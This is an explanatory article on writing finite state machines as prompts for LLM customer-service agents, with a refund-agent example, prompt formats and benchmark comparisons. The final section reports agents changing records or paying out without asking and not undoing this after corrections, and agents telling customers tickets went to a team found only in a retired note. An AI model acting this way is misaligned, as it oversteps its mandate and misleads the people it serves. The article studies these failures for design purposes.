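# Finite state machines as specifications for prompt-driven LLM agents

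## States, inputs and transitions, and what an LLM agent is

A finite state machine describes how something behaves over time. It has a finite list of states, which are the situations the thing can be in, and a finite list of inputs, which are the events that can reach it. A rule determines the next state, and usually some output, from the current state and the latest input. Engineers have designed circuits, lifts, traffic lights and network protocols this way since the 1950s. The textbook example is a subway turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. Pushing a locked turnstile does nothing. Pushing an unlocked one lets a passenger through and locks it again, so the effect of a push depends on what happened before it.

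A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues it. Companies now run LLMs as agents that answer customers, look things up in databases and change records. The company gives the agent a page or more of standing instructions, which often contain a procedure such as "first find the order, then check who is asking, then decide". Such a procedure is more or less a finite state machine written in prose. At every message, the model has to work out which step the conversation has reached and what should come next.

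### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop has a refund agent with five states. In START, the agent has not yet identified which order the customer means. In VERIFY, it has the order but no proof that this customer placed it. In DECIDE, it has both and must decide whether the shop's rules allow a refund. The conversation ends in one of two final states, PAID if the shop sends the money or HUMAN if a member of staff takes over.

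A fixed greeting asks for the order number. Every customer message after that counts as one of eight inputs. Six of them depend on a check that the shop's software runs on the message. An order number gives *order found* or *order not found*, account details give *identity confirmed* or *identity failed*, and a reason for the refund gives *within policy* or *outside policy*. The seventh input is a request for a person, which the customer can make at any point, and the eighth, *anything else*, covers all other messages.

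A transition is the move from one state to the next on a given input. A transition table lists all the transitions, with a row for each state, a column for each input, and the next state and output in each cell.

| State | order found | order not found | identity confirmed | identity failed | within policy | outside policy | asks for a person | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
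| START | VERIFY; ask for email and postcode | START; ask for the order number again | | | | | HUMAN; transfer | |
| VERIFY | | | DECIDE; ask for the reason | HUMAN; transfer | | | HUMAN; transfer | |
| DECIDE | | | | | PAID; one refund call | HUMAN; transfer | HUMAN; transfer | |

PAID and HUMAN have no rows because no transitions leave them. The agent can therefore issue at most one refund, since the only cell that contains a refund leads to one of these states.

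Of the table's 24 cells, 9 have an entry and 15 are blank. Twelve of the blanks pair a state with a check that belongs to another state, such as *identity confirmed* in START. Most of these should be rare, though a customer in VERIFY may well send a second order number. The other three blanks are the entire *anything else* column. If a customer in VERIFY asks how long refunds take, for example, the table has no entry for that input. Gaps like this are one way agents go wrong.

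Here is one conversation, with a customer who mistypes the order number at first.

| Step | State | What the customer sends | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | a number with a digit missing | order not found | START | ask for the order number again |
| 2 | START | the full number | order found | VERIFY | ask for email and postcode |
| 3 | VERIFY | details that match the account | identity confirmed | DECIDE | ask for the reason |
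| 4 | DECIDE | a kettle arrived cracked this week | within policy | PAID | one refund call |

LibreTexts' *State Machines*, a chapter from an MIT engineering course, uses tables like this to follow a machine through time. Given the initial state, the sequence of inputs and the transition table, anyone can fill in the rest mechanically. In the refund agent, the "Input" column requires judgement, because someone or something has to decide that a sentence about a cracked kettle counts as *within policy*.

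### The formal definition

Written out in full, the machine is a tuple (Q, I, O, q₀, δ, λ, F):

- Q is a finite set of states, here START, VERIFY, DECIDE, PAID and HUMAN.
- I is a finite set of inputs, here the eight column headings.
- O is a finite set of outputs, here three questions, the refund call and the transfer.
- q₀ is the initial state, START.
- δ: Q × I → Q is the transition function. For example, δ(START, order found) = VERIFY.
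- λ: Q × I → O is the output function. For example, λ(DECIDE, within policy) = one refund call.
- F ⊆ Q is the set of final states, PAID and HUMAN.

At step t the machine is in state q_t and receives input i_t. The output is λ(q_t, i_t) and the next state is q_{t+1} = δ(q_t, i_t). Apart from F, the set of final states, this is the definition in *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (2024), a paper on inferring machines from their observed behaviour. A traffic light can run indefinitely and needs no final states, but a conversation has to end. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a framework that runs LLM tasks as state machines, therefore includes a set of states in which the process ends. The set of all states must also be finite. LibreTexts describes a counter whose states are all the integers, which fits the same scheme, but its transitions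 could not all be listed in a table.

A machine whose output depends on both the state and the input, as λ does above, is a Mealy machine. In a Moore machine, the output depends on the state alone. The refund agent can be either kind, because all transitions into a given state have the same output. For instance, every cell that leads to HUMAN contains a transfer. If the shop wanted the agent to apologise when an identity check fails, but not when the customer asks for a person, a Mealy machine could put different outputs in the two cells, while a Moore machine would need two separate HUMAN states. LLM frameworks are often closer to Moore machines. In StateFlow, for example, entering a state triggers that state's list of actions.

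The refund agent is also deterministic, meaning that each pair of state and input has at most one next state. If the shop had written "when the identity check fails, ask once more or hand over", the machine would be nondeterministic, because the pair (VERIFY, identity failed) would have two next states and δ would return a set instead of a single state. For machines that only accept or reject a sequence of inputs, a standard construction turns any nondeterministic machine with n states into a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same sequences and has up to 2ⁿ states. The construction wouldn't help the shop much, because it keeps both possibilities open and the shop presumably wanted one of them.

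This is different from randomness. An LLM normally picks its words by sampling from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same conversation can differ. The specification can still be deterministic. If it is, and two runs make different moves from the same state on the same input, at least one of them has departed from the specification.

The remaining distinction is between total functions, which have a value for every pair of state and input, and partial functions, which leave some cells blank. In the 2024 definition, δ and λ of a partial machine have the same domain, so the next state and the output are always missing together. LibreTexts gives an example of a total machine, which checks whether a string runs a, b, c, a, b, c and so on. It has four states and three inputs, which make twelve pairs. The definition lists only three of them, and an "otherwise" line sends the other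 nine to a rejecting state that the machine never leaves. The refund agent has no such line, so its δ is partial, with values for 9 of the 24 pairs. Adding one would be mathematically trivial, but someone at the shop would first have to decide what the agent should do in the other 15 cases.

### A state as a class of histories

States let the shop discard most of a conversation's history. In principle, the shop could instead write a rule that maps each possible conversation so far to the right next move, but such a rule becomes unmanageable as conversations get longer. Lecture notes from the University of Pavia define the state as an encoding of everything in the past that affects how the system reacts to present and future inputs, so it can leave out the rest.

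The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, makes this exact. If L is the set of input sequences that a machine should accept, two histories x and y are equivalent when, for every further sequence z, either both xz and yz belong to L or neither does. The number of classes under this relation equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic machine that recognises L, and the classes can serve as the states (*Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification*, 2025). *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) extends the relation to Mealy machines by comparing subsequent outputs instead of acceptance.

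One customer may give the refund agent the right order number at once, while another gets it wrong twice first. Both are now in VERIFY, and the agent should respond to the same later inputs in the same way, so the two histories lead to the same state. A customer who has also passed the identity check needs a different state, because if the next input is *within policy*, that customer should get a refund and the other two should not. Two histories require separate states if even one possible continuation calls for different responses.

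The test is useful to a designer because a small change in policy can change which states the machine needs. Suppose the shop decides that a third failed lookup should send the customer to a person. START then has to split into three states, for zero, one and two failures so far. The test can also give fewer states than the designer wants. PAID and HUMAN have identical futures because the conversation ends at both, so the smallest machine would merge them. Keeping them apart still makes sense, because the shop will want to know how its conversations ended.

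The state also leaves out the order number. VERIFY is the same state for every order, but the refund call has to include the right order number. If the machine's outputs included that number, then by the test, the machine would need a separate state for each order the shop has ever taken. Designers avoid this by keeping data such as order numbers and amounts outside the state. In an LLM agent, this data is usually in the text of the conversation.

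### The agent loop

On its own, an LLM only receives text, which software first splits into short pieces called tokens, and returns more tokens. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, called the harness, is built around it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop that calls the model, the tools, the management of context and the guardrails as parts of the harness. The context is all the text that the model receives in one call. It begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that apply before the first message. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for input and output together.

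Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the general pattern is the same for a refund agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the messages so far.
2. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run some function.
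3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again.
4. When the model produces a message instead, the harness shows it to the user and waits for a reply.

In step 2 of the refund conversation above, the customer sends the full order number. The model responds with an order lookup, the harness runs it and appends the result, and the model then writes the question about email and postcode when the harness calls it again. So one row of that table takes two calls to the model. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. The trace is the record of all messages and tool calls in one run.

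When the user replies, the harness sends the whole history again with the new message at the end. It has to because, as Anthropic explains, the interface through which programs call its models is stateless, and the model has no access to earlier turns unless the harness includes them. If a prompt describes a state machine, the model therefore does not store the current state, such as VERIFY, between calls. Either the model infers the state from the conversation on each call, or the state is recorded as text or in a variable that a program maintains. The history can also lose information about the state. Bolin describes how Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a certain length, and an agent that relies on the history to find its current state then has only the information kept in that list.

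The loop is itself a kind of state machine. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic machine" as a triple (S, p, h). S is a set of states, the prompt function p turns a state into a prompt, and the harness function h takes the state and the model's response and either returns the next state, halts, or runs forever. The paper treats the model as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. Since h is deterministic, the model is the only source of randomness.

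In the simplest harness, S is the set of all possible conversations, p adds the system prompt, and h appends the latest response. Even with a limit on length, S is enormous. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a deterministic model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, though the machine would be too large to write out. The refund table sorts all the conversations in S into five groups, and the designer hopes the model will sort them the same way.

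A small state machine can also describe an agent's loop without describing its task. *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2023) gives such a machine for ReAct, a widely used scheme in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool use. The machine starts at a question, cycles through thought, action, action input and observation until it reaches a final thought, and ends with an answer. It would be the same for refunds or weather forecasts, so an agent can follow it exactly and still pay a refund before checking the customer's identity.

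### Machines already present in prompts

*FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) argues that any prompt for a multi-turn conversation has an underlying finite state machine, which designers should make explicit. It proposes seven elements for doing so: final states, agents, states, triggers, roles, an initial state and constraints. Most correspond directly to parts of the tuple. For example, triggers supply the transition function, and roles define what the agent does in each state. Constraints don't correspond directly to any part, because they are rules that hold in every state.

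"Any" may be a little strong, but the claim fits many working prompts. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer service agents, for example, requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start, even if the user has already supplied a user id. After that, the agent may give out information about orders and profiles. Before changing the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. It should transfer the user to a human only if it can't handle the request. A reader can identify at least four states in these rules: not yet authenticated, authenticated, waiting for a yes, and transferred. After a yes, the agent makes the change and returns to the authenticated state, since the policy allows a user to make several requests. Other rules, such as refusing any request about a different user, belong under Jin's constraints.

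The prompt does not keep track of the current state. Wu and colleagues describe a common practice in which one prompt sets out the whole procedure and the model, called repeatedly, must determine how far along it is. They thought it unrealistic to expect the model to get this right every time. They were writing in 2024 and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their conclusion may not hold for the models of late 2026.

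In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built state machines from recorded agent traces in twelve public datasets. The machines had 7 to 43 states, and the one for τ²-bench's retail tasks had 19. On τ²-bench, a single machine built from the traces of four LLMs could replay every step of each model's runs. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the harness shapes the pattern of behaviour more than the model does.

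The machine is small by construction, because the method creates exactly one state for each type of activity plus a starting state. It still rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of shuffled ones on the datasets where this was tested, so it does not simply accept everything. The more serious limitation is that the state records only the latest activity, so a customer's message leads to the same state before and after authentication. Because the retail policy requires a yes before any cancellation, the traces almost certainly contain cancellations that come straight after a customer's message. The extracted machine would then also accept a conversation in which the customer says hello and the agent cancels an order. By the Myhill–Nerode test, the histories before and after authentication need separate states. A good fit here therefore shows that agents move between activities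 in regular ways, but very little about whether they obeyed the policy.

Some developers implement the state machine in a program instead of giving it to the model. In CLARITY, a medical assistant on a national telehealth platform, a program moves the dialogue between six states, among them information collection, diagnostic hypothesis and emergency, while an LLM writes much of the text. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 55,000 dialogues in two months. The program still relies on a statistical classifier to identify a message as an emergency before it can move to the emergency state. The developers set the classifier to keep false alarms at about 2 percent, and at that setting it caught 49 percent of the emergencies in their test chats.

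## Ways of writing a state machine as a prompt

A designer who wants a model to run the refund agent has to write the transition table as text. Versions differ in which parts of the tuple (Q, I, O, q₀, δ, λ, F) they state and which the model has to infer. They also differ in length, and a longer version costs the shop more on every call because the harness resends the specification each time.

### Five forms of the refund agent

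The simplest form is a paragraph of ordinary prose:

```text
Help customers who want a refund. Start by asking for the order number, and
keep asking until you find the order. Then ask for the email and postcode on
the account. If they match, ask for the reason and issue a refund if the
policy allows it. If the details don't match or the policy doesn't allow a
refund, transfer the customer to a member of staff. Do the same whenever a
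customer asks for a person.
```

The paragraph version takes roughly 90 tokens. It contains all the outputs, and "start by" marks the initial state. The states have no names, though, so the model has to infer them from words like "then" and "until". The final states are also missing. In the table, no transition leaves PAID, but the paragraph would let an agent pay a refund, receive a second reason and pay again.

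Numbered steps with jumps are more explicit:

```text
1. Ask for the order number and look it up. If you find the order, go to
   step 2. If not, repeat step 1.
2. Ask for the email and postcode. If they match the account, go to step 3.
   If not, go to step 5.
3. Ask for the reason. If it is within policy, go to step 4. If not, go to
   step 5.
4. Issue one refund. End.
5. Transfer the customer to a member of staff. End.
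In steps 1 to 3, if the customer asks for a person, go to step 5.
```

This version takes roughly 140 tokens and covers nearly the whole tuple. The step numbers act as states, step 1 is q₀, each "go to" is an entry in δ, and "End" marks the members of F. The prompt still doesn't list the inputs. In step 2, "if not" should mean *identity failed*, but a literal reader could apply it to a customer who asks why the shop needs a postcode, and transfer that customer to staff.

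Google's *Live API best practices*, a guide to building voice agents, recommends listing conversational rules in the order the model should follow them. It also recommends separating things that happen once, such as taking a customer's details, from loops that can continue as long as the user likes. In a state machine, such a loop is a transition from a state back to itself. Google's sample prompt, for a career coach, has five numbered steps, but some of the conditions are in the tool definitions. For example, only the definition of the booking tool requires the client to have explicitly confirmed a date and time. A condition like this, which must hold before a transition can happen, is called a guard. Keeping guards separate from the steps makes it easy for the two to become inconsistent. Two of Google's tool definitions refer to an "Actions" step that isn't in the prompt.

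A third option is to give each state its own block:

```text
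## VERIFY
Goal: check that this customer placed the order.
Do: ask for the email and postcode on the account.
Exit to DECIDE when: the details match.
Exit to HUMAN when: they don't match, or the customer asks for a person.
```

Five blocks take a little over 200 tokens. They make Q, δ and λ explicit and keep everything about a state in one place. The model has to infer that the first block is the initial state and that a block without exits is a final state.

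OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026), also about voice agents, uses this form for an internet provider's support line. It has six phases from greeting to closing, each with a goal, instructions and an exit condition. Only the greeting's exit line names the next phase, so the model has to rely on the order of the headings for most of the transition function δ. The prompt lists Verify as one phase, but it consists of two states, before and after a retry, because the agent may try another identifier once if the account lookup fails.

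The designer can also paste in the transition table itself, which takes roughly 140 tokens in Markdown. This is the only one of the five forms that lists every input, and its blank cells show where instructions are missing. It needs an extra line to name the initial state, and the model has to infer the final states from their missing rows. A record in JSON, a common data format, contains much the same information. Here is VERIFY:

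```text
{
  "id": "VERIFY",
  "instructions": ["Ask for the email and postcode on the account."],
  "transitions": [
    {"condition": "details match", "next": "DECIDE"},
    {"condition": "details don't match", "next": "HUMAN"},
    {"condition": "customer asks for a person", "next": "HUMAN"}
  ]
}
```

The whole agent takes roughly 300 tokens in JSON because every state repeats the field names and punctuation. JSON makes Q, δ and λ explicit but, unlike the table, doesn't show which inputs a state fails to cover. But ordinary software can process it, for example to check that every "next" names an existing state. OpenAI suggests JSON for complex conversations partly because developers can store it like code and compare versions.

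The transition conditions are still written in English, so software can't easily check them. In OpenAI's example for a snowboard shop, the greeting state has two exits. One leads to asking for the customer's first name "once greeting is complete", and the other leads to asking for a phone number if the customer gives a first name. A customer who answers the greeting with a first name satisfies both conditions, so the machine is nondeterministic. The overlap is harmless here because the state that asks for a name moves straight on if the agent already has one.

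The last form is a diagram language, a notation that software can turn into a drawing. Here is the refund agent in Mermaid:

```text
stateDiagram-v2
  [*] --> START
  START --> VERIFY: order found
  START --> START: order not found
  START --> HUMAN: asks for a person
  VERIFY --> DECIDE: identity confirmed
  VERIFY --> HUMAN: identity failed
  VERIFY --> HUMAN: asks for a person
  DECIDE --> PAID: within policy
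  DECIDE --> HUMAN: outside policy
  DECIDE --> HUMAN: asks for a person
  PAID --> [*]
  HUMAN --> [*]
```

This diagram takes roughly 120 tokens and specifies Q, q₀, δ and F exactly, with [*] marking both the start and the end. It leaves out O and λ, so a model given only this diagram would have the transition from *order found* to VERIFY but no instructions for what to ask there. The designer can add the outputs to the arrow labels or describe them separately. DOT, the language of the drawing program Graphviz, has the same strengths and gaps but uses somewhat more punctuation per arrow.

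### What the forms cost

*What is the Best Process Model Representation?* (Brissard, Cuppens and Zouaq, 2025) measured these differences on larger procedures. Its dataset has 55 descriptions of business processes, each with a model that experts had drawn or checked, and the models were converted into nine notations. On average, a process took about 300 tokens in Mermaid, 500 in DOT and 1,450 as JSON lists of its elements. It took about 4,200 in BPMN, the standard XML format for business process diagrams, mostly because the file also stores the layout of the drawing. Mermaid and DOT could represent only 89 percent of the elements, so a small part of their saving comes from leaving content out.

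YAML replaces most of JSON's brackets with indentation and is a little shorter. In *PromptResponse* (2026), a study of prompts for coding tasks, the same set of prompts took up 233 KB in JSON and 209 KB in YAML, about 10 percent less, though the YAML version doesn't necessarily use fewer tokens.

The specification's length matters little for an agent as small as the refund agent. Google charges for everything in a voice session's context at every turn, so a 300-token specification would add 6,000 billed tokens over 20 turns. But audio uses about 25 tokens a second, so the specification takes up only as much context as 12 seconds of speech. Length becomes a better reason to avoid JSON when a procedure has dozens of states.

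### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Any of these forms can also mark how binding each instruction is. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* describes a Markdown format for this that began inside Amazon. SOP stands for standard operating procedure, an organisation's written procedure for a task. Each step contains rules with capitalised keywords from RFC 2119, a 1997 document that fixed the meaning of such words for authors of internet standards. As skills.sh's *RFC 2119 Keywords for SOPs* defines them, MUST is an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD is a strong recommendation that allows for alternatives, SHOULD NOT discourages something that may be acceptable in specific cases, and MAY marks an option. The VERIFY step could look like this:

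```text
Step 2: Verify the customer
- You MUST ask for the email and postcode on the account.
- You MUST NOT issue a refund until both match.
- You SHOULD ask for both in one message.
- You MAY answer general questions about refunds.
```

The formal definition has no counterpart for most of these keywords. In a deterministic machine, every filled cell is in effect a MUST, whereas MAY permits several outputs and SHOULD permits exceptions without listing them. The keywords are still useful for the blank cells. The MUST NOT line rules out a refund even when the customer sends a message the designer never thought of, and the MAY line covers the customer who asks how long refunds take.

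Strands Agents presents the format as a compromise between workflows in code, which give the most control but can need hundreds of new lines for each new behaviour, and agents that plan everything themselves, which are hard to steer. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, adds that unexpected behaviour often comes from ambiguous instructions, which force the agent to fill the gaps. Strands Agents says that Amazon teams use thousands of these procedures, but its post gives no measurements of whether the keywords help. The claim on skills.sh that agents can execute such instructions "deterministically" is too strong, because a capitalised word is still only text that the model reads.

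The keywords can also make an agent apply a rule too broadly. OpenAI's February 2026 guide recommends capital letters for key rules. But OpenAI warns that a newer voice model, gpt-realtime-2, follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, and advises developers to keep *must*, *only*, *never* and *always* for required behaviour. For example, "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything" can make an agent ask permission to look up an order's status. OpenAI suggests asking for confirmation only before actions that change the user's data.

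### FASTRIC's seven elements

FASTRIC gives the designer a checklist of seven elements instead of a notation. Jin uses the smaller tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), which has a set of inputs, Σ, but no separate outputs. The checklist's seven elements correspond to parts of the refund agent as follows.

| Element | Part of the tuple | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final states | F | PAID and HUMAN |
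| Agents | none | the model, the customer and the shop's staff |
| States | Q | START, VERIFY, DECIDE, PAID and HUMAN |
| Triggers | δ | *order found* moves START to VERIFY |
| Roles | roughly λ | in VERIFY, ask for the email and postcode |
| Initial state | q₀ | START |
| Constraints | none | never pay a refund before the identity check |

None of the seven elements corresponds to Σ, the set of inputs. This causes little trouble in Jin's example, a maths tutor for kindergarten children, because the student moves between states by typing MORE or CHANGE. Listing those triggers also lists the inputs. In the refund agent, however, a designer could fill in all seven without explaining which complaints count as *within policy*.

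The role given to a state can hide further states, as the tutor also shows. Jin gives the tutor three states, one for choosing a difficulty and one each for easy and hard problems. In the easy state, the tutor asks a question, waits for the answer, evaluates it and then asks whether the student wants MORE or CHANGE. If the student types "5" while a question is open, the tutor should mark it as right or wrong, but if the student types "5" when asked to choose MORE or CHANGE, the tutor should ask for a valid command. Because the same input calls for different responses, the easy and hard states each have to split in two, and the machine needs at least five states. The model has to keep track of the extra states, which the specification omits. Jin tested versions of this prompt with different amounts of detail, and the best amount depended on the model.

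*PromptMN* (Dovdon, 2026) proposes lighter labels that a prompt writer can add to ordinary prose. The labels start with a percent sign, can appear in any order, and mark elements such as roles, goals, constraints, plans, inputs and outputs. None of these is a state or a transition, so a state machine would presumably have to go under the plan.

### State Machine Prompting

Qi, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting*, applied the idea to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. A text interface described the game to an LLM and carried out its commands. The prompt had three components:

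- A state machine defined tactical states such as "aggressive" and "defensive", the conditions for switching between them, and the actions that belong to each.
- A behaviour tree organised the actions. This is a technique from game programming in which a selector node tries its branches until one succeeds, and a sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails.
- Separate rules covered particular situations.

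The conditions were in ordinary language, such as "when resources exceed threshold". A conventional game program would need an exact number for the threshold and a rule for every case. Qi and colleagues claim that an LLM can generalise from partial rules, so the designer doesn't have to write out the edge cases.

The system also had a memory. If o_t is the description of the game at step t and M_{t−1} is the stored memory, the model produces a tactical state s_t and actions a_t together:

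(s_t, a_t) ~ LLM(o_t, M_{t−1}, prompt), then M_t = Update(M_{t−1}, s_t)

At each step, a program fetched the last recorded tactic and added it to the model's input. The model replied with a tactic and some actions, and the program extracted the tactic by pattern matching and stored it for the next step. Although the program stored the state, the model chose every transition. In one game, the agent switched from defence to attack when it had the stronger force, kept attacking for another step, and retreated when enemy reinforcements arrived.

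Using DeepSeek-V3, the agent won every game against the built-in opponents at levels 1 to 5, 80 percent at level 6 and 60 percent at level 7. The baseline agent won none at levels 6 and 7. After seven minutes, the new agent had produced an average of 18.3 advanced units, compared with 8.4 for the baseline, which spent more of its resources on cheap ones.

That is a large improvement, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from the state machine, because the new agent had both the new prompt and the memory, and Qi and colleagues did not test them separately. The number of games may also have been small, since win rates of 100, 80 and 60 percent are possible with only five games per level. The claim about partial rules has even less support, because Qi and colleagues rely on examples of sensible play. A proper test would remove some rules and check whether the agent still behaves as they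 require. The claim is plausible, and a model would probably handle many of the refund agent's 15 blank cells sensibly. But the shop may well care exactly what the agent does in those cells, whereas an agent can win a game without making any particular move in an unlisted case.

### Whether the form changes behaviour

In its guides for voice agents, OpenAI recommends short bullets over paragraphs and words over symbols, so "IF x > 3 THEN ESCALATE" becomes "IF MORE THAN THREE FAILURES THEN ESCALATE". It also warns that too many rigid states can overload the model and make conversations feel robotic. The right place for the procedure can also depend on the system. In GPT-Live, one model handles the spoken conversation while a separate backend reasons and uses tools, and in *Voice agents* OpenAI tells developers to keep business rules in the backend's prompt.

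In *FlowBench*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the same procedures written as text, Python-style pseudocode and Mermaid flowcharts. They collected procedures for 51 scenarios, such as apartment searches and parcel deliveries, and wrote each one as a text document. GPT-4 converted the documents into the other two forms, and people checked that the content still matched. In a fourth condition, the model had its tools but no procedure.

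The model was tested in two ways. In the first, it received the correct conversation so far and had to choose the next action. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's tool calls that were right with the share of the required calls that it made. In the second, the model held a whole conversation with a user simulated by GPT-4, and the session succeeded if the user achieved every goal. These are the results, in percent, when the model knew which scenario it was in.

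| Model | Test | No procedure | Text | Code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | next tool call (F1) | 66.3 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | whole session | 35.1 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | next tool call (F1) | 59.1 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | whole session | 31.9 | 41.5 | 37.8 | 40.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | next tool call (F1) | 55.0 | 59.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | whole session | 29.8 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 34.9 |

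For single actions, flowcharts beat the next best form by about 6 points on all three models. Xiao and colleagues speculate that a flowchart makes it easier for the model to find its current state. Flowcharts had no such advantage over whole sessions, where text did best on two models and code on the third. The benchmark has only 536 sessions, so gaps of a point or two in those results mean little. Including a procedure in any form helped more consistently than the choice of form. When GPT-4-Turbo received all three forms at once, its success rate rose to 45.3 percent, but the prompt was much longer.

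An agent can also succeed in these sessions without following the procedure. For example, it can skip an identity check and still achieve all the user's goals. The strongest of the three models was GPT-4o, and late-2026 models are so much more capable that a 6-point difference from 2024 is weak evidence about them.

More recent comparisons mostly address other questions. Brissard and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to write process models from descriptions, not to follow them. A compact XML format with nested branches gave the most accurate results, although Mermaid had the best average in the researchers' own ratings of qualities such as length and readability. These findings are useful to a designer who wants an LLM to draft a state machine, but a good format for drafting may not be the best one for execution.

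*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) is closer, because it compares narrative prompts with a numbered procedure and with JSON on an electrical engineering calculation. But the two structured prompts also require the model to print every iteration of the calculation, while the narrative ones require only the final answer. Any difference in accuracy could come from the extra output rather than the form of the instructions. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) uses flowcharts to guide a customer service model without a separate program to manage the steps.

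## What the text leaves out and how it is misread

Gaps in a transition table show up as blank cells, which prose doesn't have. A refund prompt can read well and still leave the agent with two reasonable moves, and the shop may only find out when the agent makes the wrong one. This can happen in about nine common ways, and in each case a particular entry in the table would help settle which move the agent should make.

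### Blank cells

Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "Ask for the email and postcode on the account. If they match, ask for the reason," and a customer replies that they closed that email account last year. The agent could treat this as a failed identity check and transfer the customer to staff, or it could stay in VERIFY and ask for a phone number instead. The prompt doesn't specify which, so the model has to choose a transition itself. An entry for (VERIFY, anything else), such as "HUMAN; transfer", would specify what to do.

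Devanathan and colleagues (2026) deliberately created gaps like this in *Context2Agent Bench*, a benchmark in which a coding agent reads a company's documents and builds a support agent, which then talks to simulated customers. In one version, the documents no longer said which team handles exports of audit logs, so the support agent should have left the team field unchanged or handed the ticket to a person. The support agents built by six of the seven coding models failed all of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note, and told customers they had done so. Deleting the deciding clauses from two rules lowered pass rates by a median of 15 percentage points.

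All the support agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, so this isn't just a weakness of old models. But the retired note gave the model an answer to copy, and an agent without it might have handed over more often.

### The current state and the latest input

The second thing the text leaves out is the current state. Suppose the instruction is "Once you have checked the customer's details, ask for the reason", and the harness has shortened a long conversation to "the customer gave an email and postcode". The agent could be in DECIDE, if the check succeeded, or still in VERIFY, if nobody has checked the details. The entry (VERIFY, identity confirmed) → DECIDE only helps if something recorded that the transition happened. A line such as "State: DECIDE" would be enough. The model needs the current state to look up any other entry too, because the state determines the row.

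Corrections make the state harder to infer. If a customer passes the identity check and then writes "sorry, I meant my other order", the conversation contains evidence for both DECIDE and VERIFY. Devanathan and colleagues tested agents with simulated customers who gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message. The agents passed less than half as many tickets as they did with plainly cooperative customers. They had often changed a record or paid out money before the correction, and they didn't revise that action afterwards. Each ticket had only one type of customer, so some of the difference may come from the tickets.

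The third loss concerns inputs, because someone has to sort free text into the table's columns. Suppose the prompt says "Tell the customer the amount and go ahead if they say yes." The agent explains that the refund is £24 because it excludes delivery, and asks "Shall I go on?" A "yes" could mean "pay me" or "keep explaining". A table would have a separate entry for each meaning, (DECIDE, agrees to the refund) → PAID and (DECIDE, wants to hear more) → DECIDE. The entries specify what follows from each input, but not which input the customer meant, so the agent also needs to ask a question with only one meaning, such as "Shall I refund £24 to your card?" Sorting can also be too strict, as when the maths tutor in Jin's experiment rejected the reply "more".

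Asking is often the right choice, but agents tend to act instead. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) includes tasks in which the safe behaviour is to ask before changing anything. Agents mostly asked when the ambiguity was simple, but when it lay in records that depended on one another, they made changes without asking in up to 76.1 percent of cases.

### Guards that overlap or that nobody can test

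Two guards can hold at once: "If the item arrived damaged, issue a refund. If the order is more than 30 days old, transfer the customer to staff." A kettle arrived cracked 40 days ago. A reader who stops at the first rule that applies will pay, while a reader who takes the second sentence as a limit on the first will transfer the customer. Swapping the sentences could change the outcome without changing either rule. To keep the machine deterministic, the designer has to list the combinations:

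| | 30 days old or less | more than 30 days old |
|---|---|---|
| arrived damaged | PAID | HUMAN |
| not damaged | | HUMAN |

Here the shop has decided that age matters more than damage. The grid also has a blank cell for undamaged items from recent orders, a case neither sentence covers.

Rules can also conflict when an agent applies them in sequence. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the policies in τ²-Bench. Under its airline policy, "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but any reservation can change cabin. This leaves unclear whether a customer may upgrade to economy and then change the flight. In terms of states, the answer depends on whether an upgraded booking is in the same state as one bought in economy. On two tasks that depended on this question, GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 gave the expected result in only 7 of 24 runs. The maintainers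 of τ³-bench, a revised version, later allowed the upgrade and change in one task and refused it in the other, without changing the policy.

A vague guard alone makes an instruction ambiguous. "Ask for a photo if necessary" could mean asking whenever a customer reports damage without a photo, or only when the description sounds doubtful. The entry (DECIDE, damage reported without a photo) → DECIDE, with a photo request as the output, replaces "necessary" with a condition anyone can check.

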